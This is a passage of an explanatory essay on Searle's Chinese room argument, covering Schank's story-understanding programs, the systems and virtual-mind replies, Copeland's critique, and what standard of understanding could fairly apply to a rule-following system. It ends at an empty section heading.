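# Can a rule-following system be denied understanding without emptying the word, and how could anyone tell whether a system understands?

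## The Chinese room and the claim it was meant to refute

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published the Chinese room thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room, takes in Chinese writing, and sends back other Chinese characters by following instructions in English, as a computer follows a program. The instructions are so good that Chinese speakers outside take the replies for a native speaker's. The person carries out the whole program and still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough by itself to produce understanding.

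The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with comments from 27 researchers. By 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing research project of refuting Searle. Many who reject the argument agree with Searle that the person in the room understands no Chinese, but disagree with him about what follows from that.

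### Schank's story programs

Searle had in mind programs like those Roger Schank's group built at Yale University in the 1970s, which answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story leaves out. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but nearly everyone will answer that he didn't. If the story is changed so that the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip, the answer becomes yes.

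Schank's group attributed this ability to scripts. A script is an outline of a routine situation that programmers write and store in advance. The restaurant script runs from arriving and sitting down, through the menu, the order and the meal, to paying and leaving, with roles for the customer and the waiter. The group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) matched each sentence of a story to a step in the script and filled in the steps between. Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* gives a session about John, who orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story does not mention eating. SAM returned "Lobster" when asked what John ate, and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed it.

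The program answered many "why" questions fairly simply, using a small tree of goals in its restaurant script. Eating was at the top, steps such as ordering and paying were beneath it, and minor acts such as getting a menu were at the bottom. Asked why the hostess gave John a menu, the program found that act at the bottom of the tree, moved to the next goal one level up, which was ordering, and printed that it was so John could order. The script also had side paths for when something blocked a goal. The University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces a session about a burnt hamburger. The input says only that the hamburger came burnt and that John left the restaurant. SAM's output was that John did not eat it because it was overdone, and that he did not pay because he was angry and walked out.

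The program had little information beyond its scripts. Lehnert notes that even answering a plain question, such as why John ordered a hamburger, requires information that no restaurant script contains. Schank and his co-author Robert Abelson conceded in *Plans* that nobody could write a script for every possible story. A related program, FRUMP, made what the Pittsburgh slides call a classic blunder when it summarized the headline "Pope's death shakes the western hemisphere" as saying that the Pope had died and there had been an earthquake.

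Searle's argument does not rely on failures like the earthquake example, though they might suggest that these programs did not understand what they processed. He wrote that nothing in the argument depends on the details of Schank's programs and that it would apply equally to any computer simulation of human mental life. He then imagined a program that makes no mistakes at all. The argument is therefore not outdated just because its example is old or because programs have improved.

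### Strong AI

Searle granted that the programs worked as described. What he disputed was a pair of claims about them, which he called "strong AI":

1. The appropriately programmed computer literally understands the story and has other mental states.
2. The program explains how human beings understand the story.

Searle had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for precisely stating and testing hypotheses about the mind.

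The second claim was a serious proposal in psychology. According to Bower's (1979) summary of Schank and Abelson's theory, people organize part of their knowledge around hundreds of scripts, such as those for riding a bus or visiting a dentist, which they acquire through experience. If the theory is right, SAM is a rough model of what happens in a human reader.

Searle said in a footnote that he was not attributing the first claim to Schank himself. But Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, had described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand", and Searle could cite Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as the human kind. Searle targeted the literal claim because programmers use words like "understand" loosely, and a loose use would have given him nothing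 to refute. Even the literal claim leaves open what the understanding belongs to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schank attributes understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper and to the program in its text.

### The room, step by step

Searle tested a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. So he imagined himself in the computer's place.

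Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules are formal, which means that he can apply them by recognising the symbols' shapes alone. A third batch follows, with more English rules that specify which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. The person in the room, here called the operator, is doing by hand what the story-answering program SAM does.

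Searle then adds a comparison that retellings often leave out. The people outside also pass in stories and questions in English, which the operator answers as a native speaker. In time he becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that people outside cannot tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he knows what the English hamburger story is about, whereas in the Chinese case he does not even know that there is a hamburger or a story.

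The idea of a person carrying out a program by hand predates Searle. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a list of steps in plain language that someone who didn't know the game could follow to produce real moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers doubt a human being could run every program this way. Most participants in the debate grant Searle that a person could run the program he describes, and the interesting disagreements are about what follows from that.

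### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A "computing system" here is anything that can run a program, including a human being. On that reading, the conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 follows from strong AI, because if the program produces the understanding, it must do so in every system that runs it. Premise 2 rests on the thought experiment. Searle offers little further support for it because it seems quite obvious to him that he would not understand a word.

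Searle argues that if running the program does not make the man understand Chinese, it does not make a computer understand it either, because, as he wrote in a later restatement, "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". Harnad (2005), who defends the argument, makes the same inference in his summary, *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, concluding that the computer does not understand because Searle does not. Critics have mostly attacked this inference. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the operator is only one part of what runs the program, so his failure to understand Chinese does not settle whether the whole system of operator, rules, stored symbols and working notes understands it.

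Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, a narrower claim than the argument is often thought to make. He held that brains are machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial machine could think too if it had what he called the causal powers of a brain. His case was weaker against the second claim of strong AI, that programs explain human understanding. He admitted he had not disproved that something like a program plays a part in it, and said only that nobody had given the slightest reason to think so.

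### Syntax, semantics, intentionality, functionalism

Four technical terms run through the whole dispute, and the hamburger will do for all of them.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them. The operator can recognise the Chinese word for "hamburger" by its shape and apply the rule for what to write after it. Semantics is what the symbols mean, for example that this word stands for a patty of minced beef in a bun. Searle uses the room to argue that a computer has syntax but lacks semantics, and that no amount of syntax is enough to produce semantics. This thesis is broader than the narrow argument, so a philosopher could reject it while accepting that the operator learns no Chinese.

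Intentionality is the property of being about something. It has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The diner's belief that his hamburger is burnt is about the hamburger, and so is his wish for another one, but a vague unease about nothing in particular lacks intentionality. A printed menu is also in some sense about hamburgers, but arguably only because people read it that way. Searle held that any intentionality computers seem to have is likewise in the minds of the people who program them, type the input and interpret the output.

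Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. On this view, the belief that the hamburger is burnt is whatever state the sight of charred meat normally produces and which leads someone who wanted a decent lunch to complain. Neurons can play that role, and so in principle can transistors or people passing slips of paper. The physical material, or substrate, does not matter as long as the pattern of causes and effects (the functional organization) stays the same. Strong AI relies on the computational form of the theory, in which the roles that matter are roles in processing information. The Chinese room is an objection to the claim that substrate does not matter. If the right program produces understanding in any substrate, it must do so in a man with a pencil, and Searle expected readers to find that incredible.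 A functionalist can reply that readers' disbelief is weak evidence about so strange a case.

### What "understanding" can mean

People use the word for at least three things, and arguments about the room often slide between them.

One sense of "understanding" is grasping what words mean, and this is the sense Searle needs. He says the difference between the two cases is that he knows what the English sentences mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean.

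Another sense of understanding is grasping why something is so. A foreigner with a good dictionary and no experience of restaurants could know every word of the hamburger story and still be puzzled that the man left without paying. Lehnert had this sense in mind when she wrote, describing SAM, that understanding how two events are related shows itself at least partly in the ability to build a causal chain between them. SAM did build such chains, from the burnt hamburger to the man's anger to the unpaid bill. On Searle's view this cannot count as grasping why, because a chain of symbols that mean nothing to the system gives no reasons, however well it reads to the programmer. Someone who thinks of understanding as a capacity to connect, predict and explain will find that conclusion hasty. SAM had a little of that capacity, in the situations for which it had scripts.

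The third is the feeling of having grasped something. It can occur separately from the other two, since people often feel that they have followed an explanation and then cannot use it. Writers disagree about how much of Searle's argument depends on this feeling. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, claims that the 1980 paper does not mention consciousness. The word does appear, in a passing remark that other kinds of chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it". But Wright is right that Searle's original argument is about meaning, and Searle never says in it that understanding has to be felt. By 2010 Searle was describing the room as a proof about "consciousness or intentionality", a shift that the Stanford Encyclopedia says the original argument does not directly support.

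The difference matters because readers of the thought experiment imagine being the operator and notice that the feeling of understanding is missing. If understanding has to be felt, nobody may ever be able to say whether a computer has it. Wright therefore prefers to define understanding as the use of information-processing structures that work like those on which human understanding depends. With this definition, people can investigate whether a computer understands. But it also builds much of functionalism, the view Searle was contesting, into the word.

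### Clear cases, and zero

Some of Searle's critics objected that "understanding" has so many senses and degrees that it was too vague to carry his argument, and that in many cases no fact settles whether something understands, so we have to decide. Searle agreed but said this didn't affect his argument, which needed only the clear cases where the word literally applies and the clear cases where it doesn't. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He said his car and his adding machine understood nothing. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but he considered this a metaphor in which we extend our own purposes to our tools. Searle wrote that a programmed computer literally understands only what the car and the adding machine do, so its understanding is zero, while his understanding of German is partial.

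This is a sound answer to the complaint about vagueness. A vague word can still have clear cases, and the operator's failure to understand Chinese is as clear as any. The answer gives less support to Searle's claim that the computer has zero understanding. Nobody doubts that an adding machine understands nothing, but the computer in dispute produces answers that a native speaker cannot tell from her own, and it is not obviously a clear case of anything. Searle classes it with the adding machine because of the room argument, so his claim is only as secure as the inference from the operator's lack of understanding to the computer's, which an appeal to clear cases cannot justify.

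Searle's opponents suspect that he has no reason for denying that the room understands. Marginal Revolution's *The Chinese Room Thinks* (2022), a blog post prompted by the output of a Google language model, called the denial that the computer understands "little better than a statement of religious faith or speciesism". The post argues that no single neuron in a person's head understands anything either, but the system does. To answer this charge, a defender of Searle needs a definition of understanding that gives a reason for excluding the room. A definition would be empty if it marked no difference anyone could detect, explain or use, or if it only restated which things are excluded.

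Even a good definition would establish only what understanding consists in. It would leave open what counts as evidence that any particular system, including a human being, understands. The people outside Searle's room have only the answers to go on, and the answers are equally good in the language the operator understands and in the one he does not.

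## Which thing is said to understand: the operator, the whole system, or an agent the system produces

Even if the answers that come out of the room are evidence of understanding, they don't show who or what has it. The operator says he doesn't understand Chinese, and most of Searle's critics accept this. They propose that something else in the room understands it, but they disagree about what that is.

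### The systems reply

The systems reply credits the understanding to the whole system. Searle heard it from AI researchers before he published his example, and he labelled it "Berkeley" after where he had met them. Its defenders point out that the operator works with a large ledger of rules, data banks of Chinese symbols, and pencils and scratch paper. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out instructions. Margaret Boden, another critic, pointed out that the operator is conscious and a processor is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought this difference explained the appeal of Searle's example. Readers who imagine the room from the operator's chair take the viewpoint of a component that normally has none, and so they overlook the system as a whole.

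Searle doubted that anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" would find it plausible that a man who does not understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, make up a system that does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had reprinted Searle's paper with a critical commentary, objected to the phrase "bits of paper" in a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. A program that could pass for a native speaker would be many orders of magnitude larger than any that then existed, so Dennett suggested picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle had already told him in a letter that size was irrelevant, because no amount of paper adds anything to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody thought it did, and that his claim was that the whole has an ability none of its parts has. People enjoy pizza, for example, but it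 would be futile to look inside them for the part that enjoys it.

The textbook page *Responding to Searle* also points out that Searle lists the contents of the room but leaves out how they work together. A human being described in the same way, as a quantity of carbon, oxygen and a few other substances, would not sound able to follow a story either. As the textbook notes, this does not make the systems reply correct, but it does mean that an unimpressive list of parts is no argument against it.

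### The operator learns the ledger by heart

Searle's main answer was to imagine that the operator memorizes the rules and the data banks and does all the calculations in his head. He could then work outdoors, without the room. Handed a question in Chinese about a story, he would write an excellent answer, still without knowing that the story was about a hamburger. The whole system is now inside him. Searle concluded that if he doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

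This argument works well against anyone who thinks the paper made the difference. If the ledger only stored information, moving that information into the man's head should not destroy any understanding that was there before. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the case of Otto, from the literature on the "extended mind", who loses his memory and regains his ability to recall things by keeping a notebook. If a person can keep an ability while moving information out of his head, he ought to gain one by moving information in. Yet the operator has memorized everything and apparently still understands no Chinese. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, one of the few to side with Searle on this point, calls the memorized version "decisive", as Robert Damper reports in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*.

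### From a person to the processes inside him

The philosopher Jack Copeland examined only whether Searle's conclusion follows, leaving open whether anything in the room understands. *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* describes the original argument as moving from "handling the symbols does not enable the operator to understand Chinese" to "handling the symbols does not enable the whole system to understand Chinese". The second claim does not follow from the first, just as a clothing firm may sell many pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner has never sold any there.

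Memorizing the rules repairs the logic, because it lets Searle add two premises:

1. The whole system is part of the operator.
2. If a person cannot understand Chinese, no part of him can.

With these premises, the conclusion does follow. Premise 2 is the one readers tend to supply without noticing. Its general form, which covers any ability and not just understanding Chinese, is what Copeland calls the "Part-Of" principle. He observes that Searle never argues for it.

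He also offers a counterexample. AI researchers kidnap a man, connect his skull to a keyboard and a screen, and imprint a program on a small, spare area of his cortex. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past, present and future. The man sees the formulas go in and the proofs come out but understands neither, so part of him can prove theorems that he cannot. In another version, from Copeland's 1993 book, the captive's brain tissue solves tensor equations, which physicists use. By 2002 he had added a more ordinary example. Modules in the brain solve such equations whenever someone catches a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper.

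Searle might answer that the captive can prove the theorems after all, since a part of him does. But Searle would then have to disregard the captive's sincere denial while relying on the operator's equally sincere denial to settle whether the operator knows Chinese.

Damper calls the kidnapping scenario "totally implausible". He also objects to Copeland's comparisons with companies, on the ground that the law creates companies precisely so that they can own and do things on people's behalf. Neither objection saves the general principle, because one possible exception is enough to refute it. Searle has a better defence. "Prove" and "solve" describe getting a result, which an adding machine also does, though on Searle's view it understands nothing. He could therefore give up the general principle and claim only that no part of a person *understands* a language the person doesn't, whatever else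 those parts can do.

Copeland considers this retreat to a narrower principle and thinks it unpromising. He argues that if the gang made the captive's liver emulate a brain, and wired it to the outside world in the same way, every form of cognition would supply an exception. But this persuades only readers who already believe that such a liver would understand, and Searle would ask whether it had the brain's causal powers or merely copied the brain's pattern of activity. Copeland's argument therefore does not refute the narrow principle, but Searle needs the principle to be true and gives no reason to think that it is.

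Copeland was not defending the systems reply. He agreed with Searle that its supporters assume what they ought to prove, and he thought that Schank's program SAM did not understand its stories. Damper sees little difference between Copeland's point and the systems reply, because one can also read the reply as the modest claim that understanding *could* belong to the whole system, which would include Copeland's point.

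### A second agent

Premise 1 can also be challenged. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block argued that a man who memorized the program would not become the system. They thought the situation would be more like multiple personality, with two distinct persons in one head.

In the spring of 1980, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He compared the man who has memorized the rules to Mr. Hyde, and the process the man carries out in his head, which conducts the Chinese conversation, to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". He noted that the two men in Stevenson's novel seem to take turns with one body, whereas Searle's Hyde interprets a program that specifies Jekyll, reading and carrying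 out each instruction. Hyde is therefore at work whenever Jekyll converses, but it doesn't follow that he knows what Jekyll knows. McCarthy didn't specify the other conditions, so his comment identifies something that might understand Chinese but doesn't show that it does.

The virtual mind reply holds that what understands is a further agent, distinct from both the operator and the whole system, that exists because the system is running. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this agent to a video game character. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese alongside a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither description fits the console. The philosopher John Haugeland used the distinction against Searle's memorizing argument in 2002. Searle asks what it would be like if he consciously carried out the operations that, according to the theory, suffice to implement *another*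 mind. Haugeland answers that Searle's experience doesn't matter, because he is only the implementer.

Cole developed the idea by asking what the conversation would contain. To pass for a native speaker, a system would have to handle questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" as well as stories about restaurants, and the operator's own height and breakfast would not affect its answers. Cole then supposed that one program handles questions in both Korean and Chinese, with a different set of memories behind each language. Some invented answers illustrate this, with the operator replying for himself in English.

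| Question | Answer in Chinese | Answer in Korean | Operator's answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you grow up? | Chengdu, above my parents' noodle shop | Busan, near the harbour | Denver |
| What did you have for breakfast? | Rice porridge | Nothing, I overslept | Eggs |
| Do you know Korean? | Not a word | Of course | No |
| Do you know Chinese? | Of course | No | No |

If there is real understanding behind both the Chinese and the Korean answers, then whoever understands the Korean questions knows Korean and whoever understands the Chinese ones does not, so they must be two different minds. Neither mind is the operator, who knows neither language. They can't both be the whole system, because there is only one system, and there is no reason to identify it with one mind rather than the other. Cole concluded that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that produce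 them.

The conclusion depends on the initial supposition. A novelist could carry on two correspondences under invented names, with contradictory life stories, without creating any extra people. The operator isn't like that novelist, because he doesn't know what either correspondence is about, but a sceptic will say that the programmers are. A defender of the plain systems reply can say that the whole system may know both languages, and that its Chinese answers falsely deny knowing Korean because the Chinese part of the program has no access to the Korean part. Cole's case most strongly undermines using the operator's own report as evidence, because if the answers express anyone's knowledge of Chinese, that knowledge isn't his.

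### Squiggles and squoggles

Searle anticipated this kind of reply in his 1980 paper. Even if the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, he thought them "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows what "hamburgers" refers to and answers questions by drawing inferences from the story. The Chinese subsystem "knows only that 'squiggle squiggle' is followed by 'squoggle squoggle'". It is the part of the English subsystem that follows English rules for handling meaningless shapes, not a separate Chinese speaker. Dividing the man up therefore doesn't help, because the Chinese subsystem understands no more Chinese than he did in the room.

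He then asked what independent reason anyone had for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese. As far as he could tell, there was only the fact that the man takes in and gives out the same symbols as a native speaker, with a program in between. In other words, the man passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a typed conversation. But whether passing that test is enough was one of the things in dispute. Searle's example was meant to show two systems that both pass, only one of which understands. To insist that the other must understand too, because it passes, is to beg the question. (He also thought that the same reasoning would credit the stomach with a mind.)

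The charge is fair against anyone who infers understanding from the answers alone. It does not apply to McCarthy, because of his proviso, or to Copeland, who never makes that inference.

Searle improved his position in the New York Review of Books exchange. He accepted that a whole can have features that its parts lack, as a body of water is liquid although no molecule in it is. But he wrote that levels were irrelevant here because "neither level has any way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols". The man alone has no way to do this, and neither does the man together with the Library of Congress. A library provides more symbols and rules, but nothing that connects the Chinese word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle complained that nobody on the other side had even begun to explain how that connection could come about.

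Copeland's logical point does not apply to this objection, which no longer infers from the part to the whole. Anyone who says that the system understands has to answer it. But the objection also relies much less on the story about the man. It now excludes the system on the thesis that rules for handling symbols by their shape can never give the symbols meaning, and the room was supposed to be the evidence for that thesis. Searle went straight on to support the objection with the memorizing argument, which still contains the hidden premise.

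Another difficulty is that "squiggles" describes only what the *operator* knows about the Chinese symbols, which is that one shape follows another. A program that could answer any question about the story would also have to keep track of who ordered, what arrived and whether anybody paid. Searle can reply that this is only more shapes. Perhaps it is, but the operator would see the same thing either way, because he follows one rule at a time.

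Harnad and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose both sided with Searle against the idea of an additional mind. Harnad dismissed the suggestion that some other configuration of Searle's parts might understand as "ad hoc" and as "heroics", and wrote that such speculation shows only that the Chinese room argument is not a proof. Damper remarks that Harnad's opponents would happily agree. But an argument can be good without being a proof, and Harnad's complaint is that his opponents have invented an understander only to avoid Searle's conclusion.

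Penrose appealed to a later variant that Searle called the Chinese gym. A hall full of people who speak only English do the work of the units and connections in a neural network, a computing system loosely modelled on brain cells. In Copeland's detailed version, they pass each other coloured tokens according to lists. Penrose enlarged the hall to the size of India. He found it very implausible that a "disembodied 'understanding'" would accompany a person's carrying out a program without affecting that person's own consciousness. Copeland thinks the gym makes the bad inference easier to see, since nobody would expect a person handing over tokens to pick up Chinese, whatever the whole arrangement could do.

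Cole's 1984 thought experiment challenges Penrose's kind of intuition by supposing that each of your neurons is conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced someone who understands English, and they would be mistaken. Implausibility from a component's point of view is therefore a poor guide to whether the components together produce understanding. But the thought experiment doesn't make understanding in the gym any more likely, because people have other grounds for believing that a brain produces someone who understands English, and Cole's story supplies no such grounds for the gym.

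### What the operator's report is evidence of

Copeland asks why anyone should consult the operator when the question is whether the whole system understands. The system would answer, in Chinese, that it understood perfectly, but that can't settle the question, because whether its output expresses any understanding is in doubt. The operator's "no" doesn't settle it either if he is reporting only on his own understanding.

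In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger Zinbiel gives the room two slots, one for English and one for Chinese. When the question "Do you know what we've been discussing?" comes through the English slot, the operator writes back that he wasn't aware of any discussion, though he had suspected some sort of language program. The same question through the Chinese slot gets the Chinese for "Of course I know." The causes of the English answer are all inside the man's skull, and the Chinese program plays no part in producing it. Zinbiel concludes that Searle uses one cognitive system as a proxy for another, and adds that a sensible operator would decline to give an opinion on the room, much as he would decline to review a film he had watched one pixel at a time.

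Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, questions whether the operator's report that he understands no Chinese settles even his own case. When people know no Chinese, this is normally plain both to them and to whoever is questioning them. In Searle's case these two sources of evidence conflict, because the man who has memorized the program finds no understanding in himself but gives superb answers. Letting what he finds in himself override his answers gives first-person reports a special authority. Someone who thinks that understanding is a kind of conscious experience will grant them that authority, but a functionalist won't, and neither will a behaviourist, who defines mental states by what people do and are disposed to do. In Hauser's view, the thought experiment gets its result by assuming one of the theories it was supposed to decide between. Perhaps the man understands Chinese unconsciously.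 Hauser even suspects that anyone capable of such a feat of memory would start to see what the symbols meant, and Damper argues that the feat is so far beyond human powers that Searle cannot know what it would be like.

*Responding to Searle* offers a possible parallel in a person under post-hypnotic suggestion who plays chess while denying any knowledge of the rules. This person may in fact know how to play. But the textbook also explains why the parallel does little to help Searle's opponents. They wanted to show that a computer could understand Chinese in the straightforward way that Chinese speakers do. If they can claim only that the man has a peculiar form of understanding that he denies having, they can claim no more for the computer.

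Hauser also overstates how much the case against the operator's understanding depends on introspection. The man fails tests that any observer could check. He can't translate the story into English, and he wouldn't know what to pick up if shown the Chinese word for hamburger and a tray of food. The good Chinese answers are evidence of his understanding only if they are *his* answers, and Cole's case suggests that they are not. So his report that he doesn't understand Chinese, together with these failures, is good evidence that he doesn't, but almost no evidence about whether anything he implements does.

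Searle replied to such worries that intuition had nothing to do with it. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, he wrote that the story reminds us of "a conceptual truth that we knew all along", the difference between manipulating the elements of a language and understanding what they mean. He therefore doesn't have to rely on introspection, but he also can't use the story as evidence. Readers who doubt that this distinction excludes a programmed system won't recognize that conclusion as something they already knew.

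### Who begs the question

Michael Shaffer (2009) argues in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* that both sides assume their conclusions. He distinguishes two versions of the systems reply. In one, the operator knows Chinese in some important sense, and in the other, the room knows it although the operator doesn't. He argues that supporters of either version merely assert that handling symbols by rule is enough for understanding. Searle merely asserts the opposite if he calls it a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. If he relies on the story instead, he can get from the man to the general conclusion only by adding the premise that if the operator lacks the mental states of a native speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

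Shaffer tries to show that this premise is false by describing a possible world, which may be our own, where a law of nature makes meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from molecules. The world is otherwise just like ours. An operator there who worked with too poor a system would understand no Chinese, even though syntax would be enough for meaning in a sufficiently rich system. Nothing in Searle's story rules this out. Functionalists therefore need only claim that syntax could be sufficient for meaning, not that the room understands.

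Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the modal scope of a major premise, meaning what the word "necessarily" applies to, and that Searle's argument does not contain the error. A single possible world in which Shaffer's law holds would refute the strong claim "Necessarily, running the program does not bring understanding," but not the weaker claim "Running the program does not necessarily bring understanding." In a clarification that Hauser cites, Searle committed himself only to the weaker claim, that it is not the case that having the program necessarily implies having a mind.

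Even the modest claim requires one possible case in which the program runs and nothing understands. Searle meant the Chinese room to be that case, but he described only an operator who runs the program without understanding Chinese. This doesn't show that the whole system, or a further agent the system produces, lacks understanding too. The replies to Searle don't show that the system or such an agent does understand Chinese. Copeland proves only that the inference from the operator to the system fails, and McCarthy and Cole identify who would understand the questions if anyone did.

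## The argument that a fair definition must include the whole system

If Searle's story does not settle whether the whole system understands Chinese, his critics can ask what standard people use when they credit one another with understanding, and apply it to the room. Many of them think the room meets that standard, and that anyone who still denies that it understands is relying on an irrelevant difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". In his view, Searle contradicts himself by describing a machine that speaks the language but doesn't understand it.

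No single critic sets out the whole argument. Assembled from several of them, it runs as follows:

1. A fair criterion of understanding applies alike to people and to all other systems.
2. The ordinary criteria for understanding a language are answering questions in it, drawing inferences, explaining, correcting mistakes and learning.
3. The room, as Searle describes it, meets all of these.
4. So anyone who counts a native speaker as understanding Chinese, but not the room, must add a further condition.
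5. No such condition does any work. It has no observable consequence, or it only restates that the room is out, or it has no explanatory or practical use.
6. A definition that depends on a condition of that kind is empty.
7. So any fair definition that is not empty includes the whole system.

Supporters of this argument ask anyone who excludes the system to give a reason, and they predict that the reason will have no bearing on whether the system understands. They don't have to show how a man and a ledger could come to understand anything.

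### The hamburger, criterion by criterion

Some invented exchanges, all of them in Chinese, show what the room would have to do with the word "hamburger".

| Criterion | What someone outside does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Asks whether the man ate the burnt hamburger | "No." |
| Inferring | Asks whether the restaurant made money on him | "No, it lost the price of the meat." |
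| Explaining | Asks why anyone would mind a burnt one | "It's dry and tastes of charcoal." |
| Correcting | Writes that hamburgers are made of ham | "Usually beef, in spite of the name." |
| Learning | Mentions that this restaurant makes its hamburgers from lentils, and later asks whether a vegetarian could order one | "Here, yes." |
| Picking out | Sets down a tray with a hamburger, a pie and a sandwich, and asks which is the hamburger | Nothing better than a guess |

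Searle's own description covers stories and questions about them. For correcting and learning, the rules would also have to make the operator write new entries on his scratch paper and consult them later, so that a remark about lentils at noon could change an answer at three. But Searle wrote that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing, so he can't object to a program that learns. Premise 3 is true of written conversation because he stipulated it. Part of what he stipulated is now real, since the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger".

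A native speaker shut in the room would also fail the tray test, but she would pass it as soon as someone let her out, whereas the ledger has no such ability. The philosopher Georges Rey remarked in 1986 that the isolated system in the room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who senses and acts in the world. Anyone who denies that the text-only room understands for this reason is using an ordinary criterion and needs no hidden condition. Searle can't rely on this argument, because he also denied that a robot with a camera and arms would understand. Whether such connections supply meaning is a separate dispute.

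Premise 2 also has a weakness, because understanding may not consist in meeting the five criteria, even though people plainly judge it by them. Searle observed in a footnote that "understanding" implies both having certain mental states and the truth or success of those states. He set the success aside, but all five criteria measure it. Schank's changing use of the word illustrates the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in 1978 he meant by "understand" only that SAM could link the events of a story into a causal chain, which it did. By 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

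Writing in 2002, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt thought nobody could settle the matter without a definition that provides a test. They accepted that Searle had refuted the thesis that whatever passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. But they defended the claim that people can program a computer to satisfy the ordinary criteria convincingly, and they thought existing programs already showed this. On this view, meeting the criteria is very good evidence of understanding, and most supporters of the central argument are entitled to claim no more than that.

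### How anyone knows that other people understand

Premise 1 is supported by an argument that Searle heard at Yale and called the other minds reply. People know that others understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer passes the same behavioural tests, consistency requires saying that it understands Chinese too.

Searle thought this objection deserved only a short answer. He wrote that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he attributes cognitive states to them, not how he knows they have such states. He argued that it couldn't be just computation and its output, because those can exist without the cognitive state. He added that "it is no answer to this argument to feign anesthesia", since cognitive science takes for granted that minds are real and knowable, as physics does with physical objects.

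The distinction is a good one. A nurse knows from a thermometer that a patient has a fever, but the fever isn't the reading, and a faulty thermometer can give the same reading when there is no fever. Similarly, two systems could give the same evidence of understanding when only one of them understands. But Searle still has to explain why evidence that is good enough for a neighbour is not good enough for the room. The critics surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia add that presuppositions are sometimes false, including the ones people make about their own species. If people assume that others have minds because this helps them predict and deal with one another, the same assumption could help with computers. The Encyclopedia also describes visitors from another planet who speak our language but don't share our biology. Waiting for a brain scan before judging whether they understand might offend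 them, and could be risky.

Searle said more about evidence in his answer to a different objection, which described a robot with a computer in its skull, a program that simulated every synapse of a human brain, and behaviour that nobody could tell from a person's. Searle agreed that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with intentionality, as long as they knew nothing more about it. He thought people credit apes and dogs with mental states because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour and can see that the animals are made of similar stuff. Behaviour therefore counts as evidence for him, but later discoveries can override it. If the robot turned out to contain a man matching meaningless symbols by rule, he would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

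This is compatible with premise 1. Searle applies the same standard to people and machines, since he also denies that the operator, a human being who gives perfect Chinese answers, understands Chinese. The accusation of prejudice against machines is therefore too quick. His critics can still dispute whether discovering that a system runs a formal program is a reason to stop crediting it with understanding. It is a reason only if running a formal program cannot amount to understanding.

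### No observable consequence

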